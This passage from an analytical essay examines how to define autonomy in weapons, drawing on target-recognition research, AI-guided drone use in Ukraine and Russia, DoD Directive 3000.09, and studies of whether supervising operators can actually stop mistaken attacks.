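| Mostly civilian road | 1 | 95% | 2% | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |
| Road near the front | 500 | 95% | 2% | 475 | 10 | 98% |

The stricter threshold makes the flags more trustworthy, but the weapon would miss three of the ten targets and still attack about five vehicles that aren't targets. To find 95% of the targets and have nine out of ten flags be correct, the classifier can wrongly flag only about one in 940 of the other vehicles.

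Looking twice may not fix this, because the mistakes on the two looks usually aren't independent. If they were, the classifier would wrongly flag the same vehicle twice only 0.04% of the time, and about 96% of the double flags would be correct. But a tractor that resembles a rocket launcher from above will probably still resemble one two seconds later. A second look from another angle, or with another sensor, should help more.

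In the last two rows of the table, the software is as good as it was at the start, and only the traffic has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* calls this a label shift, in which the mix of categories changes but each category looks the same as before. This makes it hard to treat coping with uncertainty as a fixed ability of the machine. The same classifier is right 98% of the time on one road and 5% on another, so a claim about how well a weapon copes has to include where it is used.

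### Target recognition in unfamiliar places

In tests, changed conditions often reduce accuracy much more than the snow does in this example. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how neural networks recognise vehicles in radar images, running each experiment three times. The MSTAR image collection, which has been the standard test for over 25 years, shows ten types of military vehicle. The newer ATRNet-STAR collection shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place.

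On MSTAR, the main network identified 99.1% of the vehicles. Shaya then blacked out the middle of every picture, removing the vehicle and leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and retrained the network. It still got 73.3% right, when guessing would give 10%. The network could evidently learn to classify many of the test pictures from the ground alone. On the newer collection, accuracy was 90.8% with the full pictures and 63.3% without the vehicles, when guessing would give 2.5%.

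This shortcut stops working when the place changes. In another experiment, the network was trained on pictures taken on sandstone and bare soil. It identified 96.8% of the vehicles in other pictures from the same places, but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. A network given only the vehicles identified 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background was misleading the network given whole pictures. Even a different network that had first been trained on about 180,000 radar images scored only 16.8%.

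Accuracy also depended on the angle of view. At angles the network had trained on, it was mostly above 70% and reached 89%. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Training on more angles didn't help when the total number of pictures stayed the same.

Shaya also tested training data with gaps for only a few vehicle types. When no type had training pictures from the test angle and the nearest were 45 degrees away, accuracy was 22.4%. When most types had pictures from that angle and a few didn't, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the network mostly mistook them for the types it had been trained on from that angle. This could matter for a military that has many pictures of enemy vehicles but few of local farm machinery.

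The experiments show that a network can score 99% and still have very little ability to cope with a new place. This doesn't mean that a weapon would attack the wrong vehicle 77% of the time there. The network had to choose among 40 types, and confusing two kinds of lorry is harmless if the weapon only has to distinguish tanks from other vehicles. Larger networks might do better, but cheap drones can't carry them. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models so that they can run on small, inexpensive chips.

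Infrared cameras have similar problems. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) ran one detection model on four collections of images and measured how well the area it marked overlapped with the real target, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The model scored between 0.29 and 0.61 on three of them and 0.001 on the fourth, which consists of images of tiny ships taken from space. Few people would expect a model to work after such a large change, but smaller changes are routine. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes that infrared pictures from drones vary a lot with altitude, weather and time of day, even within a single collection.

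### Drone guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides evidence from actual use, mostly about what Ukrainians call last-mile guidance. A pilot flies a small drone by video, finds a target and locks on to it, and then software steers the drone the rest of the way. CSIS describes a $50 to $100 module from a company called The Fourth Law. One algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves. Because the drone doesn't need its radio link after lock-on, the enemy can't stop it by jamming the signal near the target.

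According to a March 2025 CSIS study, such guidance raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80% and reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are consistent, since one hit takes about eight drones on average at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. CSIS relied on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, and doesn't describe any comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without help, so the gain for them would be much smaller. It counts a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success, which for a tank might mean damaging it without destroying it.

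More importantly for the definition, the 70–80% measures only part of what an uncertain environment demands. The software copes with jamming, wind and movement, while the pilot has already chosen the target and deals with decoys and civilians. But tracking also involves some choice. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot who says that if he places the marker away from a car, the software adjusts to the car. This adjustment is helpful if he meant to target the car, but less helpful if he meant something else nearby.

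Accounts differ on how well it works. Manufacturers told CSIS that one popular system can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour. A pilot told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting is "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggles with vehicles on uneven ground. The Kyiv Independent describes last-mile guidance as fairly simple image software, similar to the focus tracking on a decent camera, and says much of the engineering goes into tracking a target when it passes through shadows or hides under trees.

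The technology has spread quickly since then. CSIS counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among the nearly two million that Ukraine bought or built in 2024, about 0.5%. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted to raise this share to at least half in 2025, but the Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale by early June. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) says that AI targeting became common on small short-range drones during 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who says that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

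This is good evidence that commanders find the Hornet useful, but it doesn't give a hit rate, because nobody has published how many of the 10,000 missed or how many hit something other than the intended target. Shumlianskyi, who drew on Russian examinations of debris, reports that the software suggests targets on a screen and an operator chooses one, usually from 300 to 500 metres away. In some cases the drone changed its target and attacked infantry instead. The debris can't show whether the operator ordered this or the software did it without an order. The difference matters a great deal for Thrun's measure, because an operator's order would be a change of plan, while a switch by the software might be a failure.

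Russia has gone further and tested drones that choose the final target themselves. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to select an object by itself, most likely a propane tank. The drone, which had no antenna, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people. The Insider reports that it had failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station.

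The investigators found terrain images and target categories on the drone's unencrypted computer, which are fairly direct evidence of how it worked. One expert told Kramer that the drone had trained in virtual reality, which may be relevant because a simulated street can leave out things a real one contains. But a human pilot can also hit a wall, and a single crash doesn't establish a failure rate. The case does show that choosing a target and reaching it are separate abilities. The drone may have recognised the tanks correctly, but the three people died because it couldn't get round a building.

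### Drones that attack whatever they see

Two years earlier, Ukraine had run a cruder test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts a New Scientist report that ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who disclosed the test, as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed."

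These drones handled very little of the uncertainty around them. They didn't need to distinguish soldiers from farmers, or fighting soldiers from surrendering ones. If a weapon is autonomous only when it copes well with its surroundings, the case for calling them autonomous is weak, but it is strong for a drone that recognises a white flag and breaks off its attack. A regulation based on this definition could therefore cover that drone and leave out drones that attack without making such distinctions.

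CSIS's study comes close to this result. It describes autonomy as the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision "in complex and unpredictable environments", and concludes that this was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, mainly because the technology wasn't good enough. The Bakhmut test had already taken place, but CSIS may well not have known about it, since the story only became public in 2026. Even if CSIS had known, it could have kept its conclusion, because drones that attack everything don't show that the technology has matured.

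Thrun's measure can also produce the opposite verdict, depending on what counts as a failure. If the goal is to attack only enemy soldiers, drones like these will fail often wherever other people are around. But if the goal is to destroy whatever they encounter, hitting a farmer or a decoy counts as a success, and the drones would score very well in a wide range of surroundings. A military could therefore make its weapons more "autonomous" just by lowering its standards. Testers could prevent this by fixing the goal in advance, for example to attack only lawful targets, but then the reckless drones would get a low score again.

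A supporter of the technical approach could reply that a definition of autonomy isn't supposed to measure danger, and that other rules can prohibit a weapon that attacks everyone, whether or not it counts as autonomous. This position is reasonable for an engineer, but less so for a government that wants the definition to determine which weapons need special rules. That government would have to write another rule to cover the Bakhmut drones, which the technical definition excludes.

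Another option is to define "dealing with" uncertainty as only continuing to operate despite it. The Bakhmut drones would then count as autonomous, but so would a landmine, which works in fog and rain and among people it can't identify. A better solution is to judge each task separately, as the functional approach does. The drones could fly and find people, which a mine can't, but they had no way of deciding whom to spare. A single score for autonomy would average these abilities, even though a weapon that is good at reaching people but bad at telling them apart is more dangerous than one that is bad at both.

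The ability to cope may even make a weapon safer. Kramer mentions experts who think militaries should eventually have to put AI in their weapons because an AI system, unlike an artillery shell, can check what it is about to hit. The benefit depends on how well the check works where the weapon is used, and Shaya's results are a reason for caution. But if the experts are right, a rule that applied only to weapons above a certain level of ability would give militaries a reason to leave the check out.

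## Autonomy as a relationship between operator and machine

The command-relationship approach avoids this problem, because adding a better check to a weapon doesn't change who approves its attacks. To apply it, one needs to know who activates the weapon, who chooses the particular target, who must approve the attack, who watches, who can stop it, and how late a human can still affect the outcome. The table gives the answers for the imaginary drone, which waited for approval on Monday and on Tuesday attacked any tank it found, and for an air-to-air missile with no radio link.

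| | Drone on Monday | Drone on Tuesday, radio on | Drone on Tuesday, radio off | Air-to-air missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who activates it | Operator | Operator | Operator | Pilot |
| Who chooses the particular target | Operator, from the drone's picture | Drone | Drone | Pilot |
| Who must approve the attack | Operator | Nobody | Nobody | Pilot |
| Who watches | Operator | Operator | Nobody | Perhaps the pilot |
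| Who can stop it after launch | Operator | Operator | Nobody | Nobody |
| Last chance for a human decision | Shortly before the strike | Shortly before the strike | Launch | Launch |

Nobody can call back the missile, or the drone when its radio is off. The pilot chose the aircraft that the missile is chasing, but the drone's operator chose only a valley and a type of vehicle. When the radio is on, the operator can stop the drone from attacking a vehicle that no human chose. A person can therefore choose a target without being able to stop the attack, and vice versa.

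### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out the three loop categories in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. The categories combine two tests, so they don't form a single scale of decreasing human control. A human is in the loop if the weapon needs her command and on the loop if she can override it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a human picks their targets. The pilot who fires one is in the loop but can't recall it. When the radio works, the operator of Tuesday's drone is only on the loop, yet she can still abort the attack.

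People who use the categories also disagree about where autonomy begins. Human Rights Watch calls a weapon fully autonomous if the human is out of the loop, or is on the loop but supervises so little that it makes no difference. DoD counts every operator-supervised weapon as autonomous. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) equates DoD's concept of autonomy with a human out of the loop and contrasts it with supervised systems. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself while a sailor stands ready to switch it off is therefore autonomous under DoD's definition but not under the primer's summary of that definition. For Human Rights Watch, the answer depends on whether the sailor could really intervene in time.

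### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

Engineers had already drawn finer distinctions. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer:

1. The human does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
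2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests an option, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human afterwards.
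8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does it, whether to tell the human.

Monday's drone is at level 5. Tuesday's drone is at level 6 if its radio is on and the operator has plenty of time to abort; an abort button alone is not enough. From level 7 upwards the operator has no say in the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she learns about it. The loop categories leave out what she learns, although it matters to anyone who has to investigate a strike.

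The scale ranks machines by who makes the decision, regardless of how good the decision is. A landmine would rank near the top because its own trigger determines when it explodes and it doesn't report to anyone, while a highly capable targeting computer that only offers suggestions would be at level 3.

A single rating can't adequately describe the autonomy of a machine that does several jobs. A drone may plan its route without asking, for example, but need approval to attack. In 2000 Sheridan and the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed separate ratings for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Their proposal is close to the functional approach of assessing autonomy separately for each function.

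The level of autonomy can also change during a mission, which engineers call sliding autonomy. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat that crosses the ocean by itself until it needs help to avoid a collision, when people take over remotely. Control passed the other way in earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone. According to Just Security, people piloted them for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive.

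If a drone starts choosing its own targets whenever it loses its radio link, an enemy can remove human control over its targeting by jamming the signal. The US Department of Defense addressed this in 2012 by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, if they lose contact, attack only targets that an authorised operator has already selected.

### Directive 3000.09

DoD's Directive 3000.09 contains the most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original in 2012, which may be why the directive's categories resemble his own. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it in January 2023, and Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, annotated the new text. It has three main categories:

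- An **autonomous** weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after someone has activated it.
- An **operator-supervised** weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions.
- A **semi-autonomous** weapon system is "intended to only engage" what an operator has selected, which can be a single target or a specific group of them.

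A semi-autonomous weapon can still, by itself, find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she has selected, time the shot and steer towards the target, as long as she keeps control over what it attacks.

The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon was almost identical to the 2023 one, but it ended with "a human operator" instead of "an operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. DoD also renamed "human-supervised" weapons "operator-supervised". The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so these changes don't let a computer count as the operator.

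The word "further" in "without further intervention" means that only human intervention after activation affects whether a weapon is autonomous. A military staff could spend three weeks studying a valley before launching a drone into it, and none of that work would affect whether the drone is autonomous. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, similarly describes the predominant view as defining autonomy by "contemporaneous" human input.

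It is less clear what counts as an intervention. Suppose an operator had to press a button every ten minutes to keep a drone in the air but never saw what it was attacking. The drone could still find and destroy a tank between two presses. It seems sensible to count only interventions in the choice of target or the attack itself, so the drone would still be autonomous.

A bigger difficulty is that DoD defines autonomous weapons by what they "can" do and semi-autonomous weapons by what they are "intended" to do, so one weapon can meet both definitions. Monday's drone could select and engage tanks by itself if someone changed a setting, but its users intended it to attack only the tank that the operator approved. In a July 2026 article for Just Security, Noah Tan reads the definition of autonomous weapons as covering those "able and authorized" to act alone. His reading gives the intuitive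 answer, that the drone is semi-autonomous on Monday and autonomous on Tuesday, but it adds the word "authorized" to DoD's definition.

So even this definition, the standard example of the command-relationship approach, includes a term for ability, though it requires very little. Under DoD's definition, a drone that attacks everything it sees "can" select and engage targets, even if it can't tell a soldier from a farmer.

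### Appropriate human judgment

DoD separately requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that it doesn't require manual control or a human in the loop. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, but the weapon can then operate by itself.

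Tuesday's mission could meet this standard. The operator would have exercised a good deal of judgment before the launch if she had checked that civilians had left the valley, that no friendly tanks were nearby and that the drone would run out of fuel before anyone returned, but almost none if she had picked the valley at random. This difference matters a great deal under DoD's standard of judgment, but it doesn't change how autonomous the drone is, because DoD's definition of autonomy leaves out what happens before activation.

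Tan's main complaint about the standard is that nobody has formally defined "appropriate". The US told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the term vague on purpose, since the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable up to a point, because a crew defending a ship against ten missiles has less time to decide than someone operating a drone that is looking for a parked truck. But a standard can be flexible and still rule something out, and it is hard to name a use of a weapon that this one clearly rules out but the law of war doesn't.

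The Congressional Research Service makes clear in a 2026 edition of its primer that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although many people assume it does. Tan writes that, on a natural reading, the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive fully autonomous weapon. Both can be true, because a weapon that is permissible in principle can still need an approval that nobody has publicly given.

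### When one target becomes many

Tan also criticises the term "specific target group", which separates semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. DoD doesn't explain how tightly bound such a group has to be. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

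A tank driving at 30 kilometres per hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so by then the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. Other tanks may have entered that area, and the swarm may be unable to tell which ones belonged to the formation. The commander selected a specific group at launch. Nobody has since changed the order or the software, but the swarm's task now looks a lot like Tuesday's order to attack any tank in the valley.

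A selection can therefore become outdated. DoD could partly fix this by giving each selected group a time limit and an area, beyond which the weapon would have to request approval again or turn back. DoD would still have to set the limits, which would presumably be much tighter for tanks than for bridges.

Tan is also concerned about software that doesn't fire anything. Scale AI, an American company, uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan finds it unclear where these systems would fall among DoD's categories. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande go further and argue that software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones can "select and engage" in exactly DoD's sense, even though people usually apply the definition to the drone. They want DoD's definition to cover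 any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or commands one.

Bondar and Mande's argument is strong for a command system that sends out drones by itself. If each drone attacks only the target it receives, an inspector who looked at the drones alone would find that none of them selects its own target. But Scharre and Horowitz already counted the process for choosing targets as part of a weapon system, so DoD may need a consistent reading of the old definition more than a new one. Bondar and Mande also write that their proposal would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That is much broader than their definition, since a program that schedules fuel deliveries can lead to a kill without selecting a target.

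### The directive's status in late 2026

DoD has a chance to respond to these criticisms. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to CSIS, it gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the reviews' purpose as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. This requirement concerns the weapon's relationship to human command rather than its abilities.

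The deadline fell in early September. No new version appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest available. A missed deadline wouldn't cancel it, because it is valid for up to ten years (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

Congress may also legislate. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Such a law would be harder to change than the directive, which DoD can rewrite by itself.

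### Reviews, rules and records

Much of the human role in using a weapon is administrative and takes place in offices, well before or after an attack. It includes deciding who approves a new weapon, setting the rules of engagement (orders about when and against whom troops may use force), assigning roles, and specifying what records people must keep. This work should be considered separately because officials can change all of it without changing the machine.

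Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. An older summary by the Congressional Research Service lists the approvers as the Pentagon's head of policy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a senior official responsible for research or for buying weapons. The 2023 version added a flowchart of the steps and a working group to help officials through them. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits on development.

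The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch criticises. DoD also exempts semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised ones that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks from this review. A weapon's category therefore determines how much scrutiny it gets, so a developer who wants to avoid the review has a reason to keep a human in the loop, or at least to describe the weapon that way.

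In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that DoD had not required any weapon to go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). By August 2023 an official had said that the process had started but wouldn't discuss it because the details were classified. The lack of reviews as of 2019 could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon of the relevant kind, or that developers had designed weapons to fall outside the category, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

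The directive also covers training and testing. DoD requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, and tests against realistic opponents who adapt. These requirements connect the commander's role with the machine, because a commander can exercise judgment about a weapon only if somebody has found out what it does and told her.

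A small survey suggests that the Pentagon doesn't always follow its own guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published the survey of officials working on ten military AI projects in October 2026. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four of the ten said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that helps teach people about the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and they included tools for surveillance and planning as well as for finding targets. The principles are also only a memo, whereas the directive is formal policy. Still, the survey is a reason not to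 assume that a person will actually fill a human role that exists on paper.

The administrative side can change by itself. Suppose that on Thursday a new order requires a colonel to approve any strike within 500 metres of a village, and the drone's operator to write down why she thinks each target is lawful. The drone has the same software and setting as on Monday, and it still waits for someone to press "approve". A human is in the loop on both days, but on Thursday the colonel has taken over the operator's authority to approve strikes near villages, and investigators will have a written record of the operator's reasons.

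If the drone accepts her button press without the colonel's consent, the new rule depends on her obeying it. Engineers could make the same rule harder to break by programming the drone to require a code from the colonel. Anduril's Altius drone seems to combine procedure and design. The company marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but Tan attributes the operator's final say on each attack to both the system's design and standard operating procedure. A military could presumably drop a procedure overnight, while changing the design would take at least some engineering.

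Whole organisations can change in the same way. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a new manager for unmanned systems by memo (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a plan for it to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A drone that moves to the new command will have new people in charge of it and may have new rules, but the move alone won't change how well it recognises a tank.

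If all of this counts towards autonomy, a government can reclassify a weapon by issuing a memo, and nobody can determine its category by examining the weapon alone. A definition that excludes all of it leaves out the people who decide what the operator may do. DoD compromises by keeping the definition narrow and regulating the rest separately.

### Deciding in advance

Some researchers think "command" describes the human role better than "control". Much of the international debate has been about "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. People often take it to mean that someone must supervise the weapon and be able to intervene. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, thinks this kind of control stops working when machines operate on a different timescale from people, and describes three such situations.

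Human supervision is difficult when one person is responsible for many machines at once. If 20 drones each find a possible target every two minutes, their operator gets ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each. Some machines, such as defences against incoming missiles, act too fast for a person to supervise. An underwater vehicle crossing an empty ocean is hard to supervise because the trip takes weeks, and people can't stay attentive for that long when nothing is happening.

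Devitt's solution is an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in which a patient writes down which treatments she would want if she became unable to decide. The control directive would record what a machine may do in situations where people won't be able to think properly. Before signing it, commanders would work with the system in training, trials and simulations. Engineers would slow down a fast system so that people could go through each decision, speed up a slow one, and run a swarm many times to show how its behaviour varied. The people signing would need to be confident that the system can identify legitimate targets and that humans will be accountable for using it.

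Devitt doesn't specify what such a document must contain. For Tuesday's drone, it might name the valley, limit the mission to two hours, list the types of tank, require the drone to turn back if it detects people on foot, and identify the officer who accepts responsibility. This would make the human part of the mission much larger without adding any decisions after launch. It would also fit DoD's standard of judgment quite well.

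The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient makes decisions about her own body, while a commander makes them about other people, who haven't consented. A patient's directive also goes to a doctor, who can recognize a case it didn't anticipate and ask her family what she would have wanted. The drone can act only on conditions that someone wrote down in advance and that its sensors can detect. If a ceasefire starts an hour into the mission, the directive is out of date, but no one can update it while the drone's radio is off.

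Devitt accepts part of this, treating it as an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough and conceding that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that nobody foresaw. It would still show who had authorised what and which risks they had considered. That seems valuable, but it helps the investigation more than the people in the valley.

### Orders to soldiers and orders to machines

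Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, develop the idea for military work with robots. They start from Australian doctrine, in which command has five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out the commander's orders. Hepworth and colleagues argue that the human role moves from control to command as robots become more capable, and that "meaningful human control" assumes simple machines and a supervisor who micromanages them.

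This may be unfair to the older phrase. Devitt mentions a reading that doesn't require micromanagement, in which people are in meaningful control when they are morally and legally responsible for the decisions they make with an AI system. But Hepworth and colleagues are right that constant intervention is a strange ideal for a military, since good officers don't supervise their soldiers that way.

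Their model is mission command, a practice that has roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army and that many Western militaries endorse. The commander explains what she wants to achieve, sets limits and decides how much risk to accept, and her subordinates work out how to achieve it. If she orders a platoon to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross, and the refugees use a ford instead, a good lieutenant will move to the ford. The commander doesn't have to foresee this change, because the lieutenant knows what the order was for.

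Mission command partly works with machines. A commander can give a drone a goal and limits instead of a route and still keep her authority and responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, and for several they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context and the machine's role.

The principles are harder to apply to a drone where they describe what a subordinate owes. In the Australian account, trust is mutual and initiative is a duty. A court can punish a lieutenant who fails in that duty, and she must also refuse a clearly criminal order. Engineers can program a drone to reject certain orders, which may be a very useful safeguard, but the drone has no duty to refuse and nobody can hold it to account for obeying. A lieutenant who misuses her freedom may share the blame with her commander, but if a drone with the same freedom does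 something unexpected, all the blame belongs to people, such as the commander, the designers or the officials who approved it.

A person who gives orders to a machine can therefore be a commander in the full sense, but the machine is not fully a subordinate. Military dogs also take commands and show initiative, but nobody holds a dog responsible for a bite. Using the word "command" for machines is harmless if it reminds commanders that they remain responsible after launch, but misleading if it suggests that they may rely on a drone's judgment as they would on a lieutenant's.

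A soldier or a machine can also be autonomous while under command. Hepworth and colleagues describe mission command as trusting subordinates to "act autonomously", and the platoon at the bridge still has a commander when it does so. Tuesday's drone could likewise have a careful commander, a signed directive and clear rules of engagement, and still select and engage its targets without further intervention by an operator.

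## Whether a supervising human is in control

When its radio is on, Tuesday's drone is operator-supervised, because someone is watching it and has an abort button. The main objection to the command-relationship approach is that a weapon can meet this description even though its supervisor has no real influence over what it attacks. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The command-relationship approach classifies a weapon by the part that people play in its use.
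2. In practice, officials judge that part from the weapon's design and the military's procedures, such as whether there is an abort button and whether someone is on duty to press it.
3. A weapon can pass this check even if the supervisor has too little time, information or understanding to stop a mistaken attack.
4. If she can't stop a mistaken attack, people in the weapon's path are no safer than if nobody were watching.
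5. So the approach can put two weapons in different categories even though humans have equally little control over their attacks.

Premise 2 is the easiest to dispute, because DoD and Human Rights Watch both expect a supervisor to be able to stop an attack in time. Someone who takes "can intervene" to mean this can reject the premise, but then has to find out whether a particular supervisor could have stopped the attack in time.

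Supervision is effective if the supervisor's judgement about an attack makes a difference to whether it happens, and nominal if she merely has the job and a means of stopping the weapon. One could measure effectiveness by subtracting the share of correct attacks she stops from the share of mistaken attacks she stops. If a weapon starts 100 attacks, 10 of them mistaken, and she stops 6 of the mistaken ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones, her score is 60% minus 10%, or 50 percentage points. An operator who never stops an attack scores zero. One who stops attacks at random half the time also scores zero on average, although she stops about five of the mistaken ones.

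### Six seconds to fire, ten seconds to object

An attentive operator with a working veto button may still be unable to stop an attack. For example, a gun might fire 6 seconds after it alerts her, when she needs 10 seconds to stop it: 3 to notice the alert, 5 to judge whether the target is a real threat and 2 to press the button. The gun would fire 4 seconds before she could stop it.

If the supervisor didn't judge each attack first, she could stop every one with a second to spare, because noticing an attack and pressing the button take only 5 seconds. But she would then stop the correct attacks along with the mistaken ones, which would have much the same effect as switching the gun off.

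Now suppose she works from a distance, and signals take 1 second in each direction. A considered veto takes 12 seconds, and even a blind one takes 7, which is too slow. In general, she can make a considered veto only if:

time before the weapon fires ≥ time to notice + time to judge + time to act + signal delay in both directions

A slower weapon that waits 20 seconds before attacking would give her enough time to veto a single attack. If it started three attacks at once, she would notice the alerts together but have to deal with them one at a time, at 7 seconds each. Her first veto would take effect after 12 seconds, the second after 19 and the third after 26, too late to stop the third attack. With ten alerts, she would still have time to consider only two. The weapon and the operator are the same in each case, so whether she can supervise an attack depends partly on how many others are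 happening at the same time.

These times also vary. If her median time is 12 seconds, a weapon that waits exactly 12 seconds will fire before she can stop it about half the time. She has longer if she can still abort the attack after launch. A missile that launches after 6 seconds and flies for another 8 gives her 14 seconds, but she can't stop a shell once the gun has fired.

Human control also depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. The Patriot, an American air defence system, has two modes. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that in semi-automatic mode it doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Even in semi-automatic mode, operators have a strong reason to approve whatever the computer shows them, because waiting can get the crew killed if a real missile is coming.

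Time pressure also arises outside air defence. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Both can be true, but the person making the final decision may also have less time for it. To illustrate, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a human team that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. One person reviewing them all would have about two and a half working days for each of the team's targets and less than ten minutes for each of the system's.

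### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries with people at the controls shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado also did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement and fired in self-defence.

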